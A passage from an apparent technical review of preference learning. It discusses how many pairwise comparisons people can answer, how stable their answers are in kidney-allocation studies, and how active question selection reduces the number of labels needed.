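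They did find that using more of a worker's answers always improved predictions of that worker's other choices. For artworks, the predictions improved steadily over the whole range they tested, which they take as a sign that people were discovering their tastes during the survey. But they picked the answers at random from each worker's series rather than in order, so their method can't separate discovery from the ordinary benefit of more data.

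In the main *FARPLS* study, 42 people each compared 105 pairs of robot videos, which would take 45 minutes at the pace of the first study. Some used a conventional interface, and others used one that marked key moments in the videos, highlighted unusual features and gave feedback on their progress. People with the second interface took longer but were more consistent and less bored. They also didn't report significantly more mental effort, so a slower task can be easier to keep up than a faster one.

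In *Dissuasive effect, information provision, and consumer reactions to the term 'Biotechnology'* (2019), Kulesz, Lundh and colleagues had 1,005 members of a Swedish consumer panel each compare 66 pairs of fish products for the panel's normal payment. The products differed in origin, sterilization method and price. The researchers acknowledge the concern about fatigue but cite findings that long surveys lose little reliability. They also shuffled the questions for each person so that any fatigue wouldn't always affect the same pairs.

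Checco and Demartini (2016), in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, had 600 crowd workers compare all 45 pairs of ten famous paintings. The same workers also rated each painting twice, once with one to five stars and once with any whole number. The comparisons took the most time in total. When the workers saw the three rankings without labels, 243 said the one from their comparisons matched their taste best, against 107 for the stars and 98 for the whole numbers. Forty-five quick comparisons evidently didn't tire people enough to make their answers meaningless.

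Both studies asked about every pair, which is roughly twice as many questions as a good sorting method would have needed. By the counting argument in the previous section, a perfectly consistent person needs only about 29 well-chosen comparisons to rank 12 fish products, and about 22 to rank ten paintings.

| Task | Time per pair | Pairs per person | Effort, drop-out and error |
|---|---|---|---|
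| Pictures and short clips (Sengupta and colleagues) | 3–4 seconds, then less | 100 | People sped up; researchers removed those who didn't finish |
| Job offers, 3 features (Zintgraf and colleagues) | 4 seconds | 15 | Most called the effort acceptable |
| Traffic regulation, 11 figures (Zintgraf and colleagues) | 8 and 11 seconds | 20 and 22 | Both experts chose when to stop |
| Robot videos (*FARPLS*, first study) | 26 seconds | 36 | People reported trouble staying focused |
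| Working patterns, 6 features (Dall'Ora and colleagues) | 36 seconds at most | 12 | One preference grew stronger during the survey |
| Imagined futures, 6 features (Bansback and colleagues) | – | 15 | 5% dropped out during the comparisons; reward gaps shrank by 13% |
| Long clinical texts (estimate from reading speed) | 3 minutes or more | – | – |

### Dropping out and coming back

Most people who quit the survey by Bansback and colleagues did so before the first comparison. Of the 3,330 people who entered, 1,020 left at the consent form or during questions about themselves and their health. Only 106 of the 2,310 who started the comparisons stopped before the end, and fewer left during the last five questions than during the middle five.

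But the researchers discarded the answers of another 396 people, who rushed through the whole survey in less than three minutes. Online panels usually reward people for finishing, so someone who is bored or tired may click at random rather than leave. A low drop-out rate is therefore weak evidence that people are coping with the number of questions. Similarly, when a robot learns from one user, that user may click at random if they have to finish a set of questions before the robot will start work.

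Volunteers have less reason to keep answering. *Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) describes two public polls in which website visitors chose between pairs of policy ideas for as long as they wished. In a poll for the New York City Mayor's Office, 1,436 people gave 31,893 answers, an average of about 22 each. In a poll for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, 1,668 people gave 28,852 answers, or about 17 each. The paper's figures imply that only about half of the visitors gave ten or more answers, while a small group gave a great many.

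When labels are pooled, people who answer many questions make up for those who leave early. A learner that depends on one person has no other answers to draw on. If the user stops after six questions, the learner has only those six answers, so the most important questions should come first.

The regulator for nurses in the United Kingdom sent the survey by Dall'Ora and colleagues to about 50,000 nurses, and 2.9% completed it, without being paid. The survey's 12 comparisons probably had little effect on the response rate, because most of those who didn't complete it never saw them. The low rate still matters for collecting labels from clinicians, because the few who take part may have unusual preferences.

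Even someone who isn't overloaded during one sitting may be unwilling to return. They might answer 20 questions comfortably today but refuse another 20 next week because the first set brought no visible benefit. Splitting 60 comparisons of robot videos into three sittings of about nine minutes would reduce fatigue, but each sitting might begin with a few noisy answers while the person got used to the task again, and their preferences could change between sittings. The surveys described here collected answers with a single questionnaire, so designers can't use them to estimate a return rate.

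### When tens of comparisons are too many

The number of comparisons one person can answer probably depends most on how long the options take to understand. In an hour, a person can compare about 900 pairs of pictures, 140 pairs of robot videos, or 20 pairs of long clinical texts. An estimate of "tens of pairs" is therefore much too low for pictures but about right for a surgeon with one hour to read detailed cases.

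Close choices probably take more effort than obvious ones, but a program that asks only about obvious ones learns little, because it can almost always predict the answers. Salganik and Levy warn that a program that picks the most informative pairs may not learn the most from each person, since people may dislike those pairs and stop sooner. If each chosen pair provides 1.5 times as much information as an ordinary one, but the user answers 20 instead of 30, the program learns the same amount in total.

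A person's condition can greatly change how many comparisons they can answer. Clicking takes a typical panel member almost no effort, but giving an answer tires some of the users with paralysis whom Shankar and colleagues describe. Age may matter too. The participants in the first *FARPLS* study were between 19 and 28, and Bansback and colleagues recruited nobody over 65, but many patients and users of assistive robots are older.

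High stakes give people more reason to keep answering, but people who take a decision seriously also read more slowly. Reynolds and colleagues list motivation among the things that determine how long a survey can be, and a wheelchair user who will live with the robot has a much better reason to continue than the beef buyers, who each received reward points worth about one euro. A surgeon whose answers will help decide who receives a kidney should take longer than four seconds to choose between two patients, and 60 answers given at four seconds each would have little value.

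## Are people's answers reliable enough to learn from?

Asking a person about each pair only once doesn't show whether they would have given the same answer the next day. Response stability is how often a person gives the same answer when the same comparison comes up again. The most detailed evidence on response stability in a safety-critical decision comes from studies in which people decide who should receive a kidney.

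### Ten sessions of kidney decisions

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online to choose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs, and people could take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In Study One, the patients differed in the decades of life they would gain, their dependent children, their past drinking and their criminal record. In Study Two, they differed in the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work after the transplant and their weight.

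Most pairs combined these features at random, but six pairs appeared in every session, once in Study One and twice in Study Two. The researchers designed three to be easy and three to divide people. They swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of the features to make repeated pairs harder to recognise. Each session also included two attention checks, in which the transplant would shorten one patient's life.

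The analysis covers people who gave at least 300 answers: 19 of the 30 recruits in Study One and 52 of the 82 in Study Two. For each repeated pair, the stability score is the share of a person's answers that favored the patient they chose more often. The score can't fall below 50%, and someone who answered a pair 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average.

In Study Two, average stability was between 99.0% and 99.6% on the easy pairs and between 85.8% and 87.9% on the contested ones. Individual participants' stability on the contested pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five of the 52 people never changed an answer on any of the six pairs. Answers were more stable in Study One, at 90% to 95% on the pairs meant to be contested, but only one of those pairs really divided the participants.

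Even with a score of 86%, two randomly chosen answers from the same person to the same contested pair differ about one time in five, judging by the averages and spreads that Boerstler and colleagues report.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people change their answers. On the contested pairs, answers that went against a person's usual choice took 11 to 14 seconds on average, and the others took 9 or 10. Misclicks can't explain much either, because a window in Study Two asked people to confirm every choice, and they returned to the choice for fewer than 2% of the repeated pairs. The number of differences between the patients also doesn't explain it, since one of the easy pairs differed in all five features and still had a stability of 99%.

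The closeness of the choice mattered more. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers and used that person's weights to calculate the gap between the two patients' scores. On the contested pairs, people with larger gaps gave more consistent answers (correlation 0.43).

### What a learner infers on different days

Participants saw only six of the pairs again, so Boerstler and colleagues also tested whether the rest of a person's answers implied the same preferences from one session to the next. They fitted a separate logistic model to each session. The model was a Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum of features, but it included each patient's own feature values as well as the differences between patients. They used each model to predict the person's choice in all 5.76 million possible pairs. For every two sessions of the same person, they counted how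 often the two models' predictions agreed.

In Study Two, the models agreed on 82.7% of pairs on average, with a range from 67.2% to 90.0%. Two systems trained on the same person's answers from different days would therefore give the kidney to different patients in about one pair in six.

Some of this disagreement would arise even if people answered with perfect consistency. As a benchmark, the researchers answered the same pairs using a fixed rule that gives the kidney to the patient who has waited longer, or if they are tied, to the one with more elderly dependents, and so on through the other features. Models fitted to different sessions of the rule's answers disagreed on 10.7% of pairs, compared with 17.3% for real people's answers, so more than half of what looks like human inconsistency could come from the learning method.

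The 10.7% could arise because each session has too few answers or because the model can't represent the rule. But the model can represent this rule, because a weighted sum reproduces a strict order of priorities exactly if each weight is large enough to outweigh everything below it.

The better explanation is that people gave too few answers. A session contains only about 50 different pairs, most of them random. Waiting time has four possible values, so it settles about three-quarters of the random pairs, and the number of dependents settles three-quarters of the rest. This leaves about three pairs per session for learning how the other three features matter, so the weights on those features will depend heavily on which pairs came up.

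Poor model fit is a more serious possibility with real people. Suppose someone gives priority to any patient with dependents, however many they have. A single weight per dependent can't express this, and the best compromise changes with the mix of pairs in the session. Models fitted to two sessions could therefore disagree even if the person always followed the same rule. The benchmark doesn't capture this because a weighted sum can express its rule, so poor fit may account for some of the remaining 6.6 points.

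Boerstler and colleagues repeated the analysis with random forests, which can learn thresholds. If misfit were the main cause of the extra disagreement, real people should have come closer to the benchmark rule. Instead the gap grew to 9 points, with 79.6% agreement for people and 88.6% for the rule. This is only weak evidence against misfit, because flexible models need more data and each one was still trained on a single session.

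The researchers conclude that people change how they decide from one session to the next, but the comparison with a perfectly consistent rule doesn't establish this. A person with fixed weights who sometimes wavers in close calls would also fall short of 89.3%. A better benchmark would be a simulated labeler that has fixed weights but wavers as often as the participants did.

They also found it surprising that models of different people agreed on 77.7% of pairs, only five percentage points less than models of the same person on different days. But they trained each person's model on all of that person's sessions, up to 600 answers, and each single-day model on at most 60. With equal amounts of data, the gap would probably be wider.

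### Noise or a change of mind?

A learner should average a person's answers if they vary at random, but if the person has changed their mind, averaging mixes an old preference with a new one. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish random variation from changed preferences with a larger version of the kidney study. They planned five sessions, again with 60 pairs each, and described patients by eight features. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 1,227 participants, but their results cover only the 404 who completed at least three sessions.

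When shown the same pair repeatedly, these people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other.

One finding does point to real change rather than random noise. Agreement between a person's daily models fell as the time between sessions grew, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Noise alone should cause as much disagreement between sessions two days apart as between sessions eight days apart.

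The researchers then divided people at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of their fitted models:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | Relied increasingly on their most important feature |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | Also narrowed down to fewer features |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | Kept using many features with similar weights |
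| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their weights |

A split at the median will always label about half of the people "less steady", however consistent everyone is, so the group sizes don't show how common instability is. The patterns are more useful but ambiguous. People who narrow down to one feature could be learning or getting tired, as could the nurses whose dislike of losing weekends grew during a survey. The later answers deserve more trust if people were learning, and the earlier ones if they were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and need to collect people's reasons as well.

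Instability also made people harder to predict. A neural network trained on each person's own answers was wrong 16 percentage points more often for the least steady group than for the steadiest. Some of this error is unavoidable. If someone chooses patient A 80% of the time, even a perfect model of that person will be wrong on one answer in five. But for the least steady group, the network's errors also tended to increase with the number of questions answered since training, as one would expect if their preferences were changing.

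Interviews give a better idea of why people answer as they do. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public, who imagined themselves on a hospital committee. Each compared three pairs of patients aloud, including two pairs on which participants in the earlier study had often changed their answers.

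Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the conversation. One had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, but then used it as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some said that more information about the patients might change their choice. Another, after choosing a patient, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision". Missing information could make answers unstable, because a person who imagines a patient's children as young on one day and as adults on another may choose differently even though their values haven't changed.

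Ten people used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum can't represent. Some considered only whether a patient had any dependents, as in the example above. Others ignored waiting time until it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. The interviews support the suspicion that some of the disagreement between sessions comes from a poorly fitting model, but they can't show how much.

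*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers should find out what kind of answer they have before they train on it. It distinguishes genuine preferences from preferences that people construct on the spot, artefacts of how a question is set up, and "non-attitudes", which are answers from people who have no opinion but reply anyway. Repeating a question helps detect non-attitudes but not misunderstandings, because a labeler who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give stable answers.

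Removing inconsistent labelers can also change the majority's verdict. In existing preference data, Ghafouri and colleagues found that it reversed the verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A system that learns from one user can't do this, because that user is its only labeler.

### Would experts be more consistent?

The participants in the kidney studies were lay people with nothing at stake. Doctors might answer more consistently because they have thought about such cases before, or less consistently because they notice more considerations, but neither study tested this.

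A driving study offers some evidence on expertise, but it measures agreement between people rather than the consistency of one person's answers. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, asked five people to label 151 unusual road scenes. Each scene showed the path a human driver had taken and the path a planning program proposed. Labelers answered whether the program's path added a danger, choosing "yes", "no" or "not sure".

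Three of the labelers were researchers on the project. They agreed on 79% of the scenes, with a kappa of 0.71, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The two non-researchers were less consistent. They struggled to picture the car's movement from a line drawn over camera images, and so to anticipate where it might lead.

The gap between researchers and non-researchers may have more to do with training than with expertise. Two of the three researchers gave noisier labels at first, much like the non-researchers. They improved after the team added more worked examples to the instructions, but the non-researchers never received the same training. Sun and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that lay people can't label reliably.

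Training could fix some of the remaining disagreements, because they came from factual mistakes. Labelers overlooked a car drifting across a double yellow line because they hadn't zoomed in, or they mistook a two-way road for a one-way road. But instructions can't settle a choice between a patient who has waited seven years and one who would gain twenty years, unless the hospital has already decided whether waiting time or years gained should count for more.

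People can be very consistent when they only have to describe what they see. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two chatbot responses were on a five-point scale. When they later saw the same pairs in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point.

Preferences between chatbot responses seem to be much less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared responses to their own questions and repeated 75 comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response only 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response. Still, asking people how strong their preference is can help determine which answers to rely on.

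### What wrong answers cost

Suppose that a share e of a person's answers flips at random. If the person would otherwise choose A with probability p, the learner sees A with probability

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = 1/2 + (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

If a fraction e of answers are flipped, the flips multiply the distance between a labeler's accuracy and 50% by 1 − 2e. The number of answers needed grows with the inverse square of that distance, so a close comparison needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many. When e is 12%, roughly the rate at which people went against their usual answer on the steadiest contested pair in Study Two, this is 1.7 times as many. A labeler who would have been right 60% of the time is then right 57.6% of the time, so a majority vote needs about 115 answers instead of 65 to be 95% reliable.

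| Share of answers flipped | Answers needed, compared with none flipped | What 60 answers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.04 times | 58 |
| 6% | 1.3 times | 46 |
| 12% | 1.7 times | 35 |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 22 |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 10 |

In the earlier example with five features, 60 answers gave an 81% chance of getting the direction of every preference right. If 12% of the answers flipped, the chance would drop to about 61%.

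However, this calculation applies only to flips beyond the randomness already in the Bradley-Terry model, and that randomness probably accounts for most of the instability in the kidney studies. Under the model, a person chooses the preferred patient 86% of the time when the reward gap between two patients is 1.8, and 99% of the time when it is 4.6. A person with fixed weights would therefore answer consistently on easy pairs and less consistently on close ones, much as the participants did. Multiplying the 60 answers by 1.7 would count the same noise twice, because the five-feature example already assumes a labeler who picks the option with the higher reward only about 69% of the time.

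The easy pairs are a better guide to the extra flips because the model predicts almost no flips there. People went against their usual answer on about 1% of easy pairs or less, which would raise the number of answers needed for a close comparison by only about 4%. Christiano and colleagues more cautiously assume that one answer in ten is random. Since a random answer is wrong half the time, this amounts to 5% flips and would require 1.2 times as many answers.

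Changes in preferences between days are a different problem, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes fixed weights. Suppose a user's weight on distance varies from day to day around a long-run value of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Sixty answers in one sitting would then estimate the long-run weight with a standard error of 0.35, compared with 0.29 if the weight stayed fixed. Asking 500 questions in that sitting would reduce the error only to 0.22, because even a perfect estimate of that day's weight would typically be off by 0.2. Spreading the original 60 questions over three days would give a standard error of 0.31.

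Getting people to come back is difficult. In Boerstler and colleagues' Study Two, 35% of the recruits gave all 600 answers. In the larger study, only a third of the 1,227 participants completed three sessions and 11% completed all five, although sessions took about 22 minutes and paid $12 an hour.

Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating questions at different times when the stakes are high. A repeat also gives the learner information about the person's weights, unless the person just remembers the first answer. But a few repeats measure stability only roughly. If a person's true rate of giving the same answer twice is 80%, the standard error with ten repeated pairs is about 13 percentage points, so the measured rate could easily be 70% or 90%.

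Unstable answers are also most common in close calls, which show most precisely where a person's preference switches from one option to the other. Someone who is nearly indifferent between two patients may accept either choice. But Boerstler and colleagues point out that the choice matters to the patients, and a system trained on answers from a single sitting may decide between them based on how the person felt that day.

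## Can choosing the questions well make tens of comparisons enough?

In the earlier example with five features, a learner that asked about random pairs needed about 60 answers to have a good chance of getting the direction of every preference right. Many of those answers added little information, because the two options barely differed or the user's choice was predictable. Active preference learning avoids some of this waste by choosing comparisons whose answers are likely to be most informative.

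### How the method works

The learner starts with a set of candidate reward functions and a probability for each. It scores each possible question by the expected information from its answer, asks the one with the highest score, and updates the probabilities. Then it scores the questions again, because the latest answer may have made the answers to some of them predictable.

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely candidates and the user never makes a mistake. The best question splits the candidates evenly, with 512 predicting that the user will choose A and 512 predicting B, so either answer eliminates half of them. If every question does this, only one candidate remains after ten answers. No method can do better on average. As *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) points out, a pairwise answer gives at most one bit of information, and singling out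 one of 1,024 candidates takes ten bits.

A question is less useful when most of the remaining candidates predict the same answer. If nine-tenths of them do, learning the answer provides only 0.47 bits of information on average, and a learner that always asked such questions would need about 21 of them.

Wrong answers cause more trouble. If the user errs 10% of the time, a learner that eliminates every candidate contradicted by an answer keeps the right one through all ten questions only 35% of the time. Practical programs therefore lower a candidate's probability instead of eliminating it, using Bayes' rule:

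P(candidate after the answer) ∝ P(answer if the candidate is right) × P(candidate before the answer)

If the candidates split evenly on a question and one answer in ten is wrong, the ones that predicted the user's answer go from 50% of the total probability to 90%. The others fall to 10%, but later answers can raise them again.

Errors also reduce the information in each answer, however well the learner chooses its questions:

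| Wrong answers | Most information per answer | Answers needed for ten bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 19 |
| 20% | 0.28 bits | 36 |
| 30% | 0.12 bits | 84 |
| 40% | 0.03 bits | 344 |

Tens of answers are still enough when the user is right 80% of the time, but not when every question is so close that the user is right only 60% of the time.

Real reward functions have weights that can take any value, so the learner can't list all the candidates. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) approximate the distribution over weights with a sample of 1,000 sets of weights, and draw a new sample after each round of answers.

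### Ways to score a question

The simplest rule is to ask the question whose answer is hardest to predict, but that question may compare two identical robots, and the answer would teach the learner nothing.

Volume removal, an early rule in robotics, has the same weakness. It picks the question whose less helpful answer removes the most probability from the candidates. If the question compares two identical robots, each answer has a probability of one half under every candidate, so either answer halves every candidate's probability. This counts as removing half of the total, the most that any question can guarantee, but the probabilities return to their previous values when the program rescales them to add up to one.

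Mutual information corrects this by subtracting the user's own uncertainty from the learner's:

score = H(average prediction) − average of H(each candidate's prediction)

H is the entropy in bits, which is 1 for a 50–50 prediction and 0 for a certain one. Suppose half of the candidates give A a 95% chance and the other half give it 5%. The average prediction is 50%, with an entropy of 1, but each candidate's prediction has an entropy of only 0.29, so the score is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. If the two robots are identical, every candidate predicts 50–50 and the score is 1 − 1 = 0. If every candidate gives A a 95% chance, the score is 0.29 − 0.29 = 0. The rule favours questions that the user would find easy but whose answers the learner can't yet predict. Biyik and colleagues use it because earlier work had found it consistently better than volume removal.

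A learner can sometimes choose the best behaviour without learning the reward function precisely. Two candidate reward functions may give noise different weights and still lead to the same movement, in which case there is no need to find out which is right. The maximum regret rule therefore picks two plausible candidates for which acting on one would lose the most reward if the other were true, and the user compares the best behaviour under each. The rule suits decisions in which some mistakes do far more harm than others, provided that the candidates represent those harms correctly.

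D-optimal design, an older rule from statistics, selects the questions that most increase the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. This shrinks the region where the true weights probably lie. Suppose earlier answers have given 8 units of information about the weight for speed and 2 about the weight for distance, so the determinant is 8 × 2 = 16. A question that adds one unit about speed raises it to 9 × 2 = 18, while one that adds a unit about distance raises it to 8 × 3 = 24, so the rule selects the question about distance.

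Zhao and Jun object that this can waste questions on pairs whose order is already clear. If the confidence interval for the reward gap in one pair runs from 1 to 5, it is clear which option the user prefers, even though the interval is wide. If the interval for another pair runs from −0.3 to 0.5, it is much narrower, but either option could be better. Their greedy algorithm selects the pair whose interval would have to shrink the most to exclude zero as the next question.

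They show how much this can matter when each question tests a single weight and one weight is much smaller than the rest. With five features, one of which matters a fifth as much as each of the others, a method that always reduces the widest interval needs on the order of 125 answers, while theirs needs about 30, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They aim to order every pair correctly, however close the two options are. A method that minimizes maximum regret would usually ignore the weak feature, because getting its weight wrong adds little regret.

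Zhao and Jun also prove that a more elaborate version of their method orders every pair correctly with high probability. But this guarantee isn't useful in practice when labels are scarce. With five features, 190 pairs and a 5% chance of failure, their formula puts the warm-up phase alone at more than 700,000 questions. The greedy algorithm skips the warm-up but has no such general guarantee.

### How much good questions could save

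The five-feature example shows roughly how much well-chosen questions could reduce the number of comparisons. If each feature is spread evenly over its range, the largest difference between two options in that feature is about 2.4 times the typical one. The learner can then build pairs that differ as much as possible in every feature, with three features favouring one option and two favouring the other. If it varies which features favour which option, it can estimate each weight as precisely from 19 answers as from 60 answers about random pairs.

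A threefold saving would make the task feasible for almost any user. The actual saving would probably be smaller, because the learner needs a rough estimate of the user's preferences before it can build such pairs, and some combinations of features may not exist. The calculation also assumes that the user judges these difficult trade-offs as reliably as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts.

### Tests with simulated labelers

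Most tests of active preference learning use a simulated labeler, so the researchers know the true reward function and can measure how close the learner gets. Biyik and colleagues used five simulated tasks with three to six features each, including a driving task that scored lane position, speed, heading and distance from another car. They gave the labeler random weights and measured how closely the learner's estimated weights pointed in the same direction.

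Choosing the best question can take so long that people in an earlier robot study complained about the delay. Biyik and colleagues mainly wanted to avoid this delay, so they chose ten questions at once. The user can answer these without waiting, but the first nine answers can't influence the tenth question.

The ten questions with the highest individual scores may be nearly identical, so the program also has to choose questions that differ from one another. There are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten questions from 200 candidates, so Biyik and colleagues add questions one at a time instead of scoring every set, using a formula that rewards both information and variety. For two equally informative questions with similarity s, the value of the pair is proportional to 1 − s², which is 0.19 when s is 0.9 and 0.99 when s is 0.1.

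This method learned best of the batch methods the paper compared. The paper also used one of its methods to learn real users' preferences in simulated driving and robot tasks. However, batches reduce waiting but require more questions, which is a drawback when answers are scarce. With 30 answers in batches of ten, the learner can revise its choice of questions only twice.

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compared eight scoring rules for choosing which comparisons to label when training chatbot reward models. The tests used responses from three language models and two sets of prompts, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. Each reward model was a small neural network, and D-optimal design chose comparisons using the features in its last layer. The reward models learned more from the same number of labels with D-optimal design than with the other rules, and the results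 were steadier, whether or not the design was adjusted for earlier labels.

Shen and colleagues looked at which pairs each rule picked in a small example with two features. The D-optimal rule often compared many options with a single one, a pattern that the earlier bounds for separate rewards also favour. A rule that picked pairs with the largest predicted difference repeatedly compared extreme options with many others, and the answers often provided little information.

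These experiments didn't test the rules with a few dozen expert answers. Another reward model supplied the labels, so they weren't affected by fatigue or changes of mind, as an expert's could be. The smallest batch had 125 labels, more than twice the 60 in the five-feature example. Smaller batches improved the D-optimal results, which suggests that a learner with few labels should update after every answer if it can do so quickly.

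*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that creates the two options to compare instead of choosing them from a list. It places them on either side of its current estimate of the user's favourite point, along the direction in which that estimate is least certain. In simulations with four features, this located the favourite point more accurately than choosing the options from 500 existing points.

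They also tested a version for fixed datasets on one randomly selected annotator's recorded choices between summaries of Reddit posts. It predicted those choices about as well as a search through all the available pairs, and picked each question much faster. But no one in this test answered newly built questions, so it doesn't show whether people can make sense of them. In a third test, their method matched or beat the alternatives at tuning a simulated robot's controller. Robot settings are easy to simulate even when they are invented, but an invented patient may have a combination of age, diagnosis and test results that no doctor would ever see.

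Zhao and Jun likewise report that their algorithms beat existing methods on synthetic data and existing preference datasets. The recorded answers in preference datasets are more realistic than simulated ones, but they can't show how people would respond to a series of questions chosen for their difficulty.

### An experiment on COVID-19 patient prioritisation

*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) tested question selection with real people on a safety-critical choice. During the pandemic, some hospitals had too few critical care beds for the patients who needed them. Participants imagined working in a hospital in May 2020 and helping to decide how to allocate them.

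The researchers generated 25 allocation policies, each ranking patients by age and time spent waiting. They simulated the effects of each policy in the United Kingdom between April and mid-July 2020. Participants saw 14 outcomes for each policy: the life-years saved, the overall survival rate, and the chances of survival and of getting a bed in each of six age groups. The program also used two measures of inequality between age groups, which participants didn't see, for a total of 16 features.

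Using simulated policies ensured that every option was achievable. Many surveys combine outcomes freely, but Johnston and colleagues point out that a given combination may not be achievable under any policy.

Their method, which they call "robust", keeps a set of all the weights that are consistent with the answers so far, allowing for a limited amount of inconsistency. It doesn't assign probabilities to them. For every question and every possible answer, it works out which policy it would recommend next and the lowest utility (the weighted sum of the outcomes) that this policy could have under any of the remaining weights. It then asks the question that gives the best guarantee even if the least helpful answer comes back:

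max over questions, min over answers, max over policies, min over weights: utility

Calculating the best next question takes time, so the researchers did it in advance for all 29,523 possible sequences of one to nine answers. Users didn't have to wait between questions, and the program could still adapt after every answer. The number of sequences triples with each extra question, so doing this in advance wouldn't be feasible for 30 questions.

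Johnston and colleagues recruited 250 people through Mechanical Turk and paid them $2.50 each. Each person answered a set of ten robust questions and a set of ten random ones, with the order of the sets chosen at random. Between the sets, they solved three short puzzles meant to clear their minds. The program then used each set of answers to recommend a policy, and participants chose between the two recommendations without knowing which set each came from. The researchers removed people who answered too quickly or failed other checks, leaving 193 participants, about half of whom said they worked in healthcare.

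| Final choice | People | Share of all 193 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy from the robust questions | 94 | 49% |
| Policy from the random questions | 61 | 32% |
| Indifferent, or both policies were the same | 38 | 20% |

Of the 155 people with a preference, 61% chose the policy from the robust questions. That is 33 more people than chose the policy from the random questions, and the researchers describe the method as 21% better because 33 is 21% of 155. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01), but the 95% confidence interval for the 61% runs from about 53% to 68%. The guaranteed utility of the recommended policy averaged 0.60 after the robust questions and 0.52 after the random ones.

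One strength of the design is that it compares the methods by what people choose, so nobody has to know their true reward function. Some people probably made the wrong choice in the final comparison, which would make the difference between the methods look smaller than it was.

Still, the experiment doesn't show that ten questions are enough. Participants compared the two recommendations only with each other, so both could have been far from the policy they would have liked best. The experiment also doesn't show how many random questions would have matched the ten robust ones. The program's task was easier, too, because it assumed that no weight was negative, which fixed the direction of every preference in advance. In the five-feature example, the only task was to find those directions.

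Participants spent an average of 6.5 minutes on the whole questionnaire, or less than 19 seconds per question. That is little time to weigh 14 outcomes for each of two policies, and a committee writing a real hospital's rules would presumably take much longer.

Johnston and colleagues also conclude that people's preferences were diverse, partly because 128 of the 193 people gave a unique sequence of answers to the robust questions. This is weak evidence of real differences, because about 160 would have given a unique sequence if everyone had tossed a coin at each question.

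### Informative but hard questions

The pairs that teach a learner most can be the ones people answer least reliably. In the kidney studies, people rarely changed their minds when nearly everything favoured one patient, but they often did when the features conflicted. The 19 ideal questions in the five-feature example all involve such a conflict, with three features on one side and two on the other.

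Suppose these conflicts lead the user to flip 10% of the answers, on top of the randomness in the Bradley-Terry model. The learner then needs about 34 answers instead of 19. If the user flips 20%, it needs about 67, which is more than it would need with random questions that cause no extra errors.

Choosing questions by mutual information partly addresses this problem. Biyik, Palan and colleagues proposed it for robots in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), and Nadagouda and colleagues describe their rule as balancing the learner's uncertainty against the person's ability to answer. However, the program has to predict which questions a person will find easy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, difficulty depends only on the reward gap, so two questions with equal gaps are treated as equally hard, even if a user finds it harder to choose between a fast, quiet robot and a slow, talkative one than between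 two robots that differ only in speed.

Nadagouda and colleagues model the person's confidence differently. They argue that people answer unreliably both when two options are almost the same and when they are too different to compare. In their formula, a person's judgement of an option gets noisier the further the option is from what the person wants.

Suppose a user wants the robot to stop 1.1 metres away, and the formula's noise level is 0.5. The user then has a 63% chance of picking the better option between 0.99 and 1.01 metres. The chance rises to 88% for 0.9 and 1.1 metres, but is only 66% for 0.2 and 1.8 metres, because both distances are far from what the user wants. In the usual version of the model, the last pair would be the easiest. A program that uses the new formula therefore chooses pairs whose options are moderately far apart. The idea is plausible, but Nadagouda and colleagues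 didn't test the formula by asking people to compare such pairs.

A simpler solution is to let people decline to choose. Johnston and colleagues offered an "indifferent" button and treated each press as evidence that the two policies were about equally good. People used it for only 9% of the questions, and more than half never used it. They may have had preferences, or they may have felt that they ought to pick something. A press also doesn't show whether someone considers the two policies equally good or can't work out which is better. Letting people discard pairs they can't compare, as Christiano and colleagues did, would prevent the program from treating confusion as a tie, but those questions would produce no labels.

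### When the learner's assumptions are wrong

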